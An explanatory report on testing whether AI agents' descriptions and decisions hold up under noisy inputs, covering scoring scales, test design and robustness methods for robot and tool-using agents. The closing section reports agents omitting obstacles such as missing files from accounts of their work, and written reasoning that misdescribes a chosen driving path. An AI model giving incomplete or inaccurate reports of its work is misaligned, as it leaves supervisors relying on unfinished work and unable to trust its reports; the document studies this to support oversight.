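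*On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) describes the problem of scales in memory research. In its example, people remember less after 20 seconds than after 5, and the drop is larger in one condition than in the other. The larger drop doesn't necessarily mean that people forget faster, because the share of correct answers is only an indirect measure of how much information they have kept, and the relationship between the two may be curved. Loftus drew four possible relationships. In the condition with the larger drop, forgetting was faster under two of them, equally fast under one, and slower under another.

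Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) point out in *On the interpretation of removable interactions* that on a 100 km drive, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. They also describe an invented experiment in which damaging the print slows young and old readers by the same number of milliseconds. According to a standard model of response times, the same delay means a larger loss of evidence for the young readers, who are faster, so the damage would have affected them more.

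Loftus argues that the probability of a correct answer is interesting only as evidence about an underlying process. That view suits a researcher who wants to know which part of a model is fragile. Someone deciding whether to use a robot cares about the failures themselves, and nine more broken glasses per 100 attempts are equally bad whatever the robot's score on clean inputs was. Percentage points are a sensible scale for that decision, though a wrong description and a wrong decision may do very different amounts of harm.

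If noise lowers one score and raises the other, the result doesn't depend on the scale, because any scale that ranks higher accuracies above lower ones will show the same fall and rise. In the driving test, noise lowered InternVL2's behaviour score and raised its other score, but it raised Phi-3.5's behaviour score.

### When scoring makes a smooth change look sudden

Robot tests usually count only complete successes, while caption scores give credit for each matching word. Such choices can greatly affect results. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) examined reports that language models suddenly gain new abilities once they reach a certain size, and argued that the scoring had produced many of these jumps.

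Suppose a small model gets each digit of a sum right 60% of the time, a medium one 80% and a large one 95%. Accuracy per digit rises steadily with model size. But if the errors are independent, the models get a whole five-digit answer right 8%, 33% and 77% of the time, so the ability seems to appear suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they rescored the same answers by counting wrong digits, the jump became a smooth improvement. More than 92% of the sudden abilities that other researchers had reported on a large benchmark appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores.

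The same researchers also produced jumps deliberately in image recognition. Networks that classified handwritten characters improved smoothly with size when each image was scored separately, but abruptly when they got credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly. Naming a character is a description, so the jump came from the scoring, not the kind of output. All-or-nothing scoring also made the ten-step plan look fragile.

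Even a lenient score can fall sharply when errors become slightly more common. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, this happened to BLEU, the caption score in the medical-image test, when the error rate per word was small. If a BLEU score hardly moves under noise, a tester should check whether it was already low on clean images.

Later work suggests that some sudden gains in ability are real, which the paper did not rule out. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and tracked how well each predicted its training text. On a set of four-option exam questions, accuracy stayed near 25% until the prediction error fell below a certain level, then began to rise. The probability the models gave to the correct answer began to rise at the same level, even though this measure can change gradually.

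Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random starting points and the order of their data. At many sizes, some models learned to add numbers longer than those they had trained on, others failed, and few fell in between. The two clusters remained under a continuous measure of error. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, so a researcher who trained one model of each size could see either a jump or a smooth rise by chance. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not all of them.

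*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up, found that the probability of the correct answer rose predictably with the computing power used in training. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was much harder to predict, because it also depends on the probability the model gives each wrong option. Switching to a continuous score did not solve this. A decision question could therefore look fragile just because noise raises the probability of one wrong option.

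These studies varied the models' size or training and kept the inputs clean, but the same scoring effect applies when inputs are noisy. π0.5 usually succeeded with mild motion blur but almost never with strong blur. The policy may have failed abruptly as the blur increased, or its aim may have worsened steadily until the gripper missed nearly every time. Recording the gripper's closest distance to the object would help distinguish these possibilities.

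A model that scores zero may also still have a small chance of success. Schaeffer and colleagues tested small models on more sums and found that they could do some that they had seemed unable to do at all. With strong defocus blur, π0.5 failed all 200 of its runs, but a policy that succeeds 1.5% of the time would also fail all 200 about one time in 20. The difference between 0% and 1.5% matters on the log-odds scale, where a drop to 0% is infinite.

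### Floors, ceilings and unequal tests

A decision score close to chance has little room to fall, and a very easy description question can still be answered correctly after perception has worsened. Psychologists have met this problem when asking whether a disorder harms one ability more than another. *Meta-analysis of Face Perception in Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorders* compares how well people with these disorders recognise emotions in faces with how well they do other face tasks, such as recognising identity. Scores were near the maximum more often in the other tasks (39%) than in the emotion tasks (23%). The extra difficulty with emotions was 0.22 standard deviations in tasks where scores had room to vary and 0.06 in tasks where scores were near the maximum, although the difference between these two figures fell just short of statistical significance.

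One check is to calculate each test's "discriminating power", which is the variance of its scores multiplied by their reliability. A test can't detect much if everyone scores about the same or if scores are mostly luck. *The complex interaction between anxiety and cognition* uses this check before concluding that anxiety affects verbal and spatial memory differently. The values were 33 for the verbal test and 49 for the spatial one, which was not a statistically significant difference. With only 24 participants, this is weak evidence that the tests were equally sensitive.

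Scores below chance usually have a cause other than poor decisions. Zhao and colleagues partly reset a small language model and retrained it on news articles mixed with a few multiple-choice questions. Most of the retrained versions scored near 0% on four-option questions, where guessing would give 25%, because they did not produce valid answers. If noise or retraining makes a model break the required format, a tester may record a bad decision that the model did not make.

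Fine-tuning a model for only one of the two outputs also makes a comparison unequal, as with the boxes and captions in the medical-image test. Robot policies are a more extreme case, because training on movements often leaves them unable to describe anything.

Noise can hide the evidence needed for one question but not another. A smudge on a medicine box may hide the name of the drug but not the edges a robot needs to grip it, while a shadow may do the reverse. The robot would seem better at deciding in the first case and better at describing in the second, although the difference comes from which evidence was lost.

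### Asking people to judge or to decide

Oral, Dragicevic and colleagues (2023), in *Decoupling Judgment and Decision Making*, removed most of these inequalities in two experiments with 601 people in total. Everyone saw the same kinds of charts and chose among five options, including doing nothing. In one scenario, the options were players a team owner could buy. In the other, they were organisations that might deliver supplies to orphans in a war. One group answered "What is the best option?" and the other "What do you choose?"

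The researchers scored both groups by the average payoff of the option they picked. For example, a player with a 60% chance of earning 100 and a 40% chance of losing 50 has an average payoff of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40. The best of the five options scored 1, the worst scored 0, and the others were spaced evenly between them.

The first experiment found no clear difference, possibly because many people had perfect scores. In the second, which was harder, decisions were slightly more accurate than judgments. People asked for a judgment were also more likely to choose to do nothing, although the researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that people who feel responsible for the outcome may be more willing to act.

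Oral and colleagues conclude that judgments are not a safe proxy for decisions. They call the evidence suggestive, and the effects were small. They also cite an earlier experiment on choosing houses in which decisions were less accurate than judgments, so which is more accurate may depend on the task.

Both of their questions ask for the best option, so a "judgment" in these experiments is closer to a recommendation than a description. The experiments therefore don't show whether people can read a chart correctly and still choose badly, and they did not vary the quality of the charts. But they show that the wording of a question might change the answer even when the information, options and scoring stay the same.

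### A fair test, step by step

Suppose a tester photographs several hundred tables on which a glass stands near a plate. In the description question, the tester asks whether the gap between them is under 2 cm, 2 to 5 cm, 5 to 10 cm or more than 10 cm. In the decision question, the tester asks in which of four ways the robot should pick up the plate, and gives a rule that matches each range to one of the four, such as moving the glass first if the gap is under 2 cm.

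1. Ask the same model both questions about the same photographs, in separate conversations. This rules out differences between models or scenes, and it prevents one answer from influencing the other. Oral and colleagues used separate groups of people for the same reason.

2. Make both answers depend on the same information. Here, both depend only on the gap, and the decision changes at exactly the points where the description does. This rules out damage that removes the evidence for only one question. The tester can estimate how much loss is unavoidable by asking people the same questions, or by building a reference policy like the one in the supply-chain test.

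3. Match the chance levels. Each question has four options, and each option should be correct equally often. The tester should also ask both questions without a photograph, because some driving models planned about as well without images. If both scores then fall to about 25%, neither guessing nor general knowledge can explain a difference.

4. Match the clean scores, for example by leaving out some scenes on which only the decision is usually wrong. Suppose both scores start at 80%, and noise lowers descriptions to 70% and decisions to 60%. Decisions have then lost more in points, as a share of the clean score and in log-odds. This rules out the choice of scale as the explanation, provided that the same scale suits both outputs. The tester should select scenes with one set of clean runs and measure the clean scores with another, because the model will have got some scenes right by luck.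 Results for all the scenes should appear as well, since leaving out the hardest decisions may make decisions look sturdier.

5. Give the model the same training on both questions, or none on either. This rules out fragility that comes from fine-tuning one output.

6. Use several levels of noise, from barely visible to severe, and repeat the runs at each level, including the clean one. A single level might happen to fall where one score is dropping steeply and the other has reached its floor. Repeated runs show how often answers change without any noise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends separating easy cases from hard ones and varying the prompt before treating a sudden change as real.

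7. Ask the decision question again with the true gap stated in words, for both clean and noisy photographs. Suppose noise lowers decisions from 80% to 55% when the model has to see the gap, but only from 88% to 86% when it is told. Nearly all of the loss then comes from misjudging the gap. If decisions still fell by 25 points, misperceiving the gap could not explain the loss. The 12% of decisions that are wrong on clean photographs even when the model knows the gap belong to the clean-input gap.

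8. Publish the results in points, as a share of the clean score and in log-odds, along with the number of cases in which each answer was right or wrong. Clean scores will seldom match exactly, and several scales show whether the remaining mismatch affects the conclusion.

Telling the model the true gap also removes its uncertainty, so step 7 doesn't test whether the model acts cautiously when it is unsure. To test that, the tester could replace the fixed rule with a penalty for each possible mistake, ask the model how likely each range is, and work out the best choice for those probabilities.

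In a closed loop, the robot's mistakes change what it sees next, so the noisy and clean runs no longer contain the same cases. The tester can save images from both runs and ask the model both questions about each image, with and without added noise. That would separate the direct effect of noise on each answer from the effect of unfamiliar scenes that earlier mistakes led to.

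## What makes an agent's actions more reliable when its perception is imperfect?

A robot that misjudges the gap beside a glass needs better information. If its estimate is right but it still chooses the wrong movement, it needs a better policy. Researchers have tried fixes at every stage between the sensor and the action. Several work well in tests, but each has drawbacks, such as slower planning or extra training, and some depend on information that a real robot might not have.

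### Using a plan from before the damage

Repairing damaged images before they reached π0.5 recovered its performance, but the repair network had trained on the same kinds of damage. When a robot is in use, the kind and timing of image damage may be unpredictable. *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2026) presents SALT, a method that needs no examples of damage.

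SALT uses the part of a plan that the robot has not carried out. SmolVLA, for instance, plans 50 movements at a time, carries out the first eight, then takes new images and plans again. The 42 leftover movements cover the same moments as the start of the new plan. If the camera fogs up between the two plans, the leftover movements were planned from a clean image and the new ones from a fogged one.

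Across 1,000 simulated cases, the movements left over from the older plan were typically 0.643 away from the plan SmolVLA would have made from a clean image at that moment. The new movements were typically 1.294 away, so the older plan was the better guide.

SALT adjusts a small set of the policy's parameters to bring the policy's output for the damaged image closer to the movements left over from the previous plan. The policy then plans again, the robot carries out the first eight movements, and the rest become the target for the next adjustment. The adjustments build up during a task and reset before the next one.

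In the main test, strong blur or fog began partway through the LIBERO-10 tasks and lasted until the end. SALT raised average success from 43.9% to 53.2% for SmolVLA and from 58.7% to 66.0% for another policy, GR00T N1.7. With clean images, the two policies succeeded in 71.5% and 81.5% of attempts, so SALT recovered about a third of the loss for each.

The benefit seems to come from keeping information from the clean view, not from extracting more from the damaged one. When the damage was present from the start, SALT made almost no difference (32.5% without it and 32.9% with it). Using a plan from another run of the same task as the target didn't help either. SALT relies on the scene staying roughly the same. If someone moved the glass just as the camera fogged up, the leftover plan would guide the arm around the glass's old position.

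Lee and colleagues tested a real robot arm with blurred or fogged images, with the lights off, or with a mesh over one camera. The number of fully completed tasks more than doubled, from 21 to 47 out of 240, but the robot still failed to complete about 80% of its tasks.

The main drawback is delay, because the robot waits for the new plan. On a data-centre chip, SmolVLA normally took about 0.13 seconds to plan, but 0.56 seconds when it also had to adjust. To save time, a detector starts the adjustments only when the image features change suddenly. With SmolVLA, the detector went off in 26.5% of the clean runs, though this lowered success by only a point. With GR00T, it missed most cases of motion blur and fog.

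### Separating where to go from what to do

Many VLAs pass everything the VLM extracts to the action expert in one mixed stream. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) show in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* how this can cause bad actions even when the images are clean. They trained policies to rotate a carrot and to move a banana back by 5 cm, then asked them to rotate the banana. One policy, π0.5, went to the banana but moved it back, as it had in training.

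The researchers gave each attempt one point for choosing the right object, one for the right kind of movement and one for completing the task, so a policy that got only the object right would score 33%. On new combinations of object and movement, π0.5 scored 38.2% and another policy, OTTER, scored 30.6%, although both scored above 90% on the combinations they had trained on. Checking only which object the robot went to would have missed these failures.

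Their own policy, w2VLA, scored 91.7% on the new combinations. It receives the location of the object ("where") and the movement to perform ("what") as separate signals. To find the location, a VLM measures how well each small patch of the image matches the object's name, then turns these similarities into weights:

weight of a patch ∝ exp(similarity / 0.05)

If one patch has a similarity of 0.30 and another 0.20, the first gets about 7.4 (e²) times as much weight. The resulting map peaks at the banana. The "what" signal is an encoded phrase such as "rotate 90°". Each signal in turn scales and shifts the numbers that represent the robot's recent positions, and the policy uses the result to choose its next movements.

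w2VLA also receives more detailed visual information, but the researchers hid it half the time during training so that the policy couldn't simply learn to associate the look of a banana with one movement. Without this step, its score on new combinations in one scenario fell from 94.4% to 58.3%.

They then tested w2VLA in simulation with the changes that Fei and colleagues designed. The table compares its success rates with figures for π0.5 from another study.

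| Change | w2VLA, given object locations | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6% | 96.9% |
| "Sensor noise" | 88.1% | 86.7% |
| Lighting | 87.0% | 96.1% |
| Wording of the instruction | 88.6% | 86.5% |
| Objects added or moved | 67.3% | 86.0% |
| Robot's starting pose | 59.9% | 76.6% |
| Camera position | 9.8% | 72.0% |

w2VLA lost only half a point under "sensor noise", but the simulator had given it the objects' locations. The researchers did this because some of the simulated objects don't look like what they are called (the "cream cheese" is a plain blue box), so the VLM couldn't find them by name. The noise therefore had no effect on the "where" signal. Like telling a model the true gap beside the glass, this shows that decisions can survive noise when the location is right. It doesn't show that the VLM could find the object in a blurred image.

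w2VLA performed very badly when the camera was moved because it represents locations as positions in the image. Tsagkas and colleagues suggest converting these to three-dimensional coordinates, which would require a depth measurement and a calibrated camera.

A correct location also doesn't guarantee a precise movement. In one test, w2VLA controlled a real arm without help from a simulator, with three to five extra objects on the table. Its VLM still located the target clearly, but the arm's rate of successful interactions with the target fell from 100% to 66.7%. In some of the failures, the gripper closed in mid-air. There were few attempts, but we would expect this kind of failure if clutter harms decisions more than descriptions.

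### Practising with unreliable users and tools

Another approach is to train the policy on noisy input. This worked for the robot policy that Fei and colleagues trained on varied scenes and images. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model agents that serve customers and call software tools. In its method, NoisyAgent, the noise comes from users and tools rather than cameras. Simulated users make vague or inconsistent requests or add irrelevant details, and tools sometimes fail or return incomplete, misleading or redundant results.

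NoisyAgent uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each task 64 times and training strengthens the choices made in the attempts that scored better than average. At most half of the attempts include noise. Training starts without noise, then adds more and harder noise whenever the model's success rate with noise comes within five percentage points of its rate without it.

The method compares noisy attempts only with other noisy attempts, and clean ones only with clean ones. Each attempt's advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages it, is

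advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model succeeds in 80% of clean attempts and 20% of noisy ones, with a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If equal numbers of clean and noisy attempts were grouped together, every success would have an advantage of +1 and every failure −1. With separate groups, a success under noise has an advantage of (1 − 0.2) / 0.4 = +2, and a failure under noise has −0.5. Training then gives more credit for a rare success under noise and penalizes a failure there less.

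The table gives success rates averaged over six kinds of customer service, such as shops, airlines and food delivery. "Ordinary training" is the same kind of reinforcement learning without noise.

| Model and training | Clean tasks | Noisy tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 19.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | 28.6% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, NoisyAgent | 29.9% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, before training | 28.7% | 21.5% |
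| Qwen3-32B, ordinary training | 35.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, NoisyAgent | 37.7% | 32.1% |

Ordinary training raised the larger model's scores but widened the gap between clean and noisy tasks from 7.2 to 8.5 points. NoisyAgent narrowed the gap to 5.6 points and slightly improved performance on clean tasks.

Too much noise during training can make an agent less reliable. When the researchers added noise to every training attempt, the smaller model completed 13.3% of noisy delivery tasks, compared with 16.0% after ordinary training and 21.5% with the usual mixture. It also did much worse on clean tasks.

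The trained model's replies were about twice as long as those of a model given ordinary training, although it made fewer tool calls on noisy tasks. A bigger uncertainty is how well the training prepares a model for unfamiliar noise, because the noisy test, like the training, uses unreliable users and tools, and several of the same researchers helped create it. The test scores completed tasks, so we can't tell whether the model became better at working out what users wanted or at choosing what to do.

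### Running an experiment first

Neither a cleaner image nor a better-trained policy can supply information the agent has never received. In *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* (Fang and Ke, 2025), the missing information is often about how the agent's own actions work. In one task, a simulated robot arm always misses the commanded position by the same amount.

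Suppose the arm is told to go to (2, 3) and ends up at (3, 3). An agent that assumes the controls are accurate may keep sending similar commands and missing. The InfoSeeker method first prompts a language model to plan a few test movements. After the arm carries them out, the model summarises the results, for example "the arm always lands one unit too far to the right", and uses this to plan the task. To reach (4, 1), it would then command (3, 1). If the plan fails, InfoSeeker repeats the cycle.

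For each task, the table compares the success rates of InfoSeeker and the best of four other planning methods. The models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are now old.

| Task | Gemini, best other | Gemini, InfoSeeker | GPT-4o, best other | GPT-4o, InfoSeeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm that misses by a fixed amount | 6% | 80% | 12% | 22% |
| Robot with reversed controls | 18% | 46% | 8% | 44% |
| Mixing mislabelled paints | 6% | 14% | 10% | 36% |
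| Building one stack, unknown inventory | 22% | 62% | 20% | 34% |
| Building several stacks, unknown inventory | 36% | 34% | 50% | 26% |

Fang and Ke report a gain of 74 points, but only for one task with one model. With GPT-4o, the gain on the same task was ten points, and InfoSeeker did worse than the best alternative when the agent had to build several stacks.

Warning an agent that its information might be wrong was much less effective than having it investigate. On the single-stack task, the other methods received the same description of the uncertainty as InfoSeeker. The best of them succeeded in 28% of attempts, compared with 62% for InfoSeeker.

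The test movements didn't make the agent slower overall. With a one-minute limit on each attempt at the single-stack task, InfoSeeker succeeded in 98% of attempts and the best alternative in 62%. However, test movements are quick and safe in a text simulation. A real arm could hit the glass it is trying to avoid while testing its controls, and noisy sensors would force it to repeat each test. The summaries can also be misleading, and the next plan then starts from a false belief.

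### Act, look again or hand over

Like the agent in the tiger problem, an unsure robot can gather more evidence before it acts, and it may also be able to ask for help. Suppose it is 90% confident that it can reach past a glass safely. Knocking the glass over carries a penalty of 100, handing the task to a person carries a penalty of 5, and taking a second look carries a penalty of 1.

Acting now has an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10, so handing over, which has a loss of 5, is better. The robot should hand over whenever its confidence is below 95%, because the expected loss from a mistake is then more than 5.

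A second look is better still if it is informative enough. Suppose that four times in five it raises the robot's confidence to 99%, and otherwise lowers it to 54%. (The average is still 90%, as it should be before the robot knows what it will see.) At 99%, acting costs 1 on average. At 54%, acting would cost 46, so the robot hands over for 5. The expected cost of looking is therefore

1 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.8

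If nobody were available to take over, the robot would have to act even at 54% confidence, and the average loss with a second look would be 1 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 46 = 11. That is worse than acting immediately, because a second look is worthwhile only if it might change the decision, and here it would add 1 to the loss while the robot did the same thing whatever it saw.

The second look must also provide new evidence. Suppose the lens is dirty and a second image always produces the same answer as the first. The robot may treat the agreement as confirmation and raise its confidence to 99%, but it is still right only 90% of the time. The look adds a penalty of 1 and mistakes add an average of 10, again a total of 11.

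KnowNo (2023) was an early method for deciding when a robot should ask for help. A language model proposes several possible next steps and scores each one. The robot discards the options below a cutoff, acts if only one is left, and otherwise asks a person. The designers set the cutoff using examples with known answers, so that the right step stays on the list at least, say, 90% of the time. This guarantee requires new situations to resemble the examples. If the examples all had clear images, a blurred camera could leave only the wrong option on the list, and the robot would act on it without asking.

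### When confidence survives the damage but accuracy doesn't

To choose between acting and handing over, an agent needs to know how likely its action is to be right. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether models' confidence remains informative when images are damaged. They gave 13 vision-language models 849 multiple-choice questions, first with clean images and then with 19 kinds of damage at five strengths. They derived a probability for each answer from the models' internal scores for the options.

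For each question, the researchers measured the mismatch between the model's confidence and its correctness:

mismatch = |1 if correct, 0 if wrong − probability of the chosen answer|

An answer given with 90% confidence has a mismatch of 0.1 if it is correct and 0.9 if it is wrong. The second measure, uncertainty, is 0 when all the probability is on one option and 1 when it is spread evenly. The table shows how damage changed both measures.

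| Clean answer | Damaged answer | Share of comparisons | Change in mismatch | Change in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 39.9% | +0.019 | +0.029 |
| Right | Wrong | 12.0% | +0.679 | +0.106 |
| Wrong | Right | 4.8% | −0.516 | +0.012 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 43.2% | −0.006 | +0.012 |

When damage turned a right answer into a wrong one, uncertainty rose by only about a tenth of the scale on average. The change in mismatch shows how confident the models still were. If a is their average confidence in the right answers before the damage and b is their average confidence in the wrong answers afterwards, the average mismatch rises from 1 − a to b. So

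b − (1 − a) = 0.679, which gives b = 1.679 − a

The models' average confidence in their original answers can't have been more than 100%, so they must have been at least 67.9% confident, on average, in the answers that the damage made wrong. If they had been 90% confident in the original answers, they would have been about 78% confident in the wrong ones.

Confidence still had some use. A robot that acts only when its confidence is above 95% would hand over the task at 78%. But 78% is an average, and in some cases the damage made a model more confident in a wrong answer than it had been in the right one. A fixed cutoff would let the most confident of these errors through. A model can also keep the right answer but lose confidence in it, which could make a robot hand over a task it would have done correctly.

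Sui and colleagues chose questions whose answers were sensitive to image damage, so the shares in the table don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use. They also warn against treating the models' scores as true probabilities. Before using the scores to decide when to act, a tester should use damaged images with known answers to measure how often the model is right at each confidence level. If answers given with 99% confidence are right only 90% of the time, the robot in the example should look again instead of acting.

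This correction may need to differ for blur, darkness and other kinds of damage, so the robot would also have to recognise which kind it faces. The VLMs in the driving test by Xie and colleagues often failed to recognise the kind of damage.

### Checking actions and reports separately

An agent can identify the right object and still do the wrong thing, so to find out whether its actions are safe under noise, testers need to add noise and score the actions. They also need to score actions such as stopping and asking for help, and set a penalty for each. A test that counted only broken glasses would give a perfect score to a robot that handed over every task, while one that counted only completed tasks would penalise a robot for handing over when its camera failed.

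An agent's correct description of a scene is weak evidence that its action is sound, yet people who supervise agents often rely on what the agents write about their work. In one of the driving tests by Song and colleagues, a supervisor who read only the written reasoning would have approved a path that turned the opposite way. It would be safer to check the path itself, or to have a separate program block paths that come too close to an obstacle.

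Better actions don't guarantee better reports either. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, describes two models that took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had previously cited unauthorised transactions and data loss as examples of harmful actions in such settings. But in two tests, the new models more often failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

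The actions and the omissions come from different tests, so these results don't show that improving one made the other worse. A model may have noticed that a file was missing and not reported it, so the omissions aren't necessarily failures of perception. Adding instructions to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, which suggests that the models could often report the obstacles when told to.

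If an agent can't open a file and finishes without saying so, a person may also miss the chance to find the file or change the task, and may rely on incomplete work. Supervisors can catch some of these cases by comparing the agent's report with a log of the files it tried to open and the errors it received.
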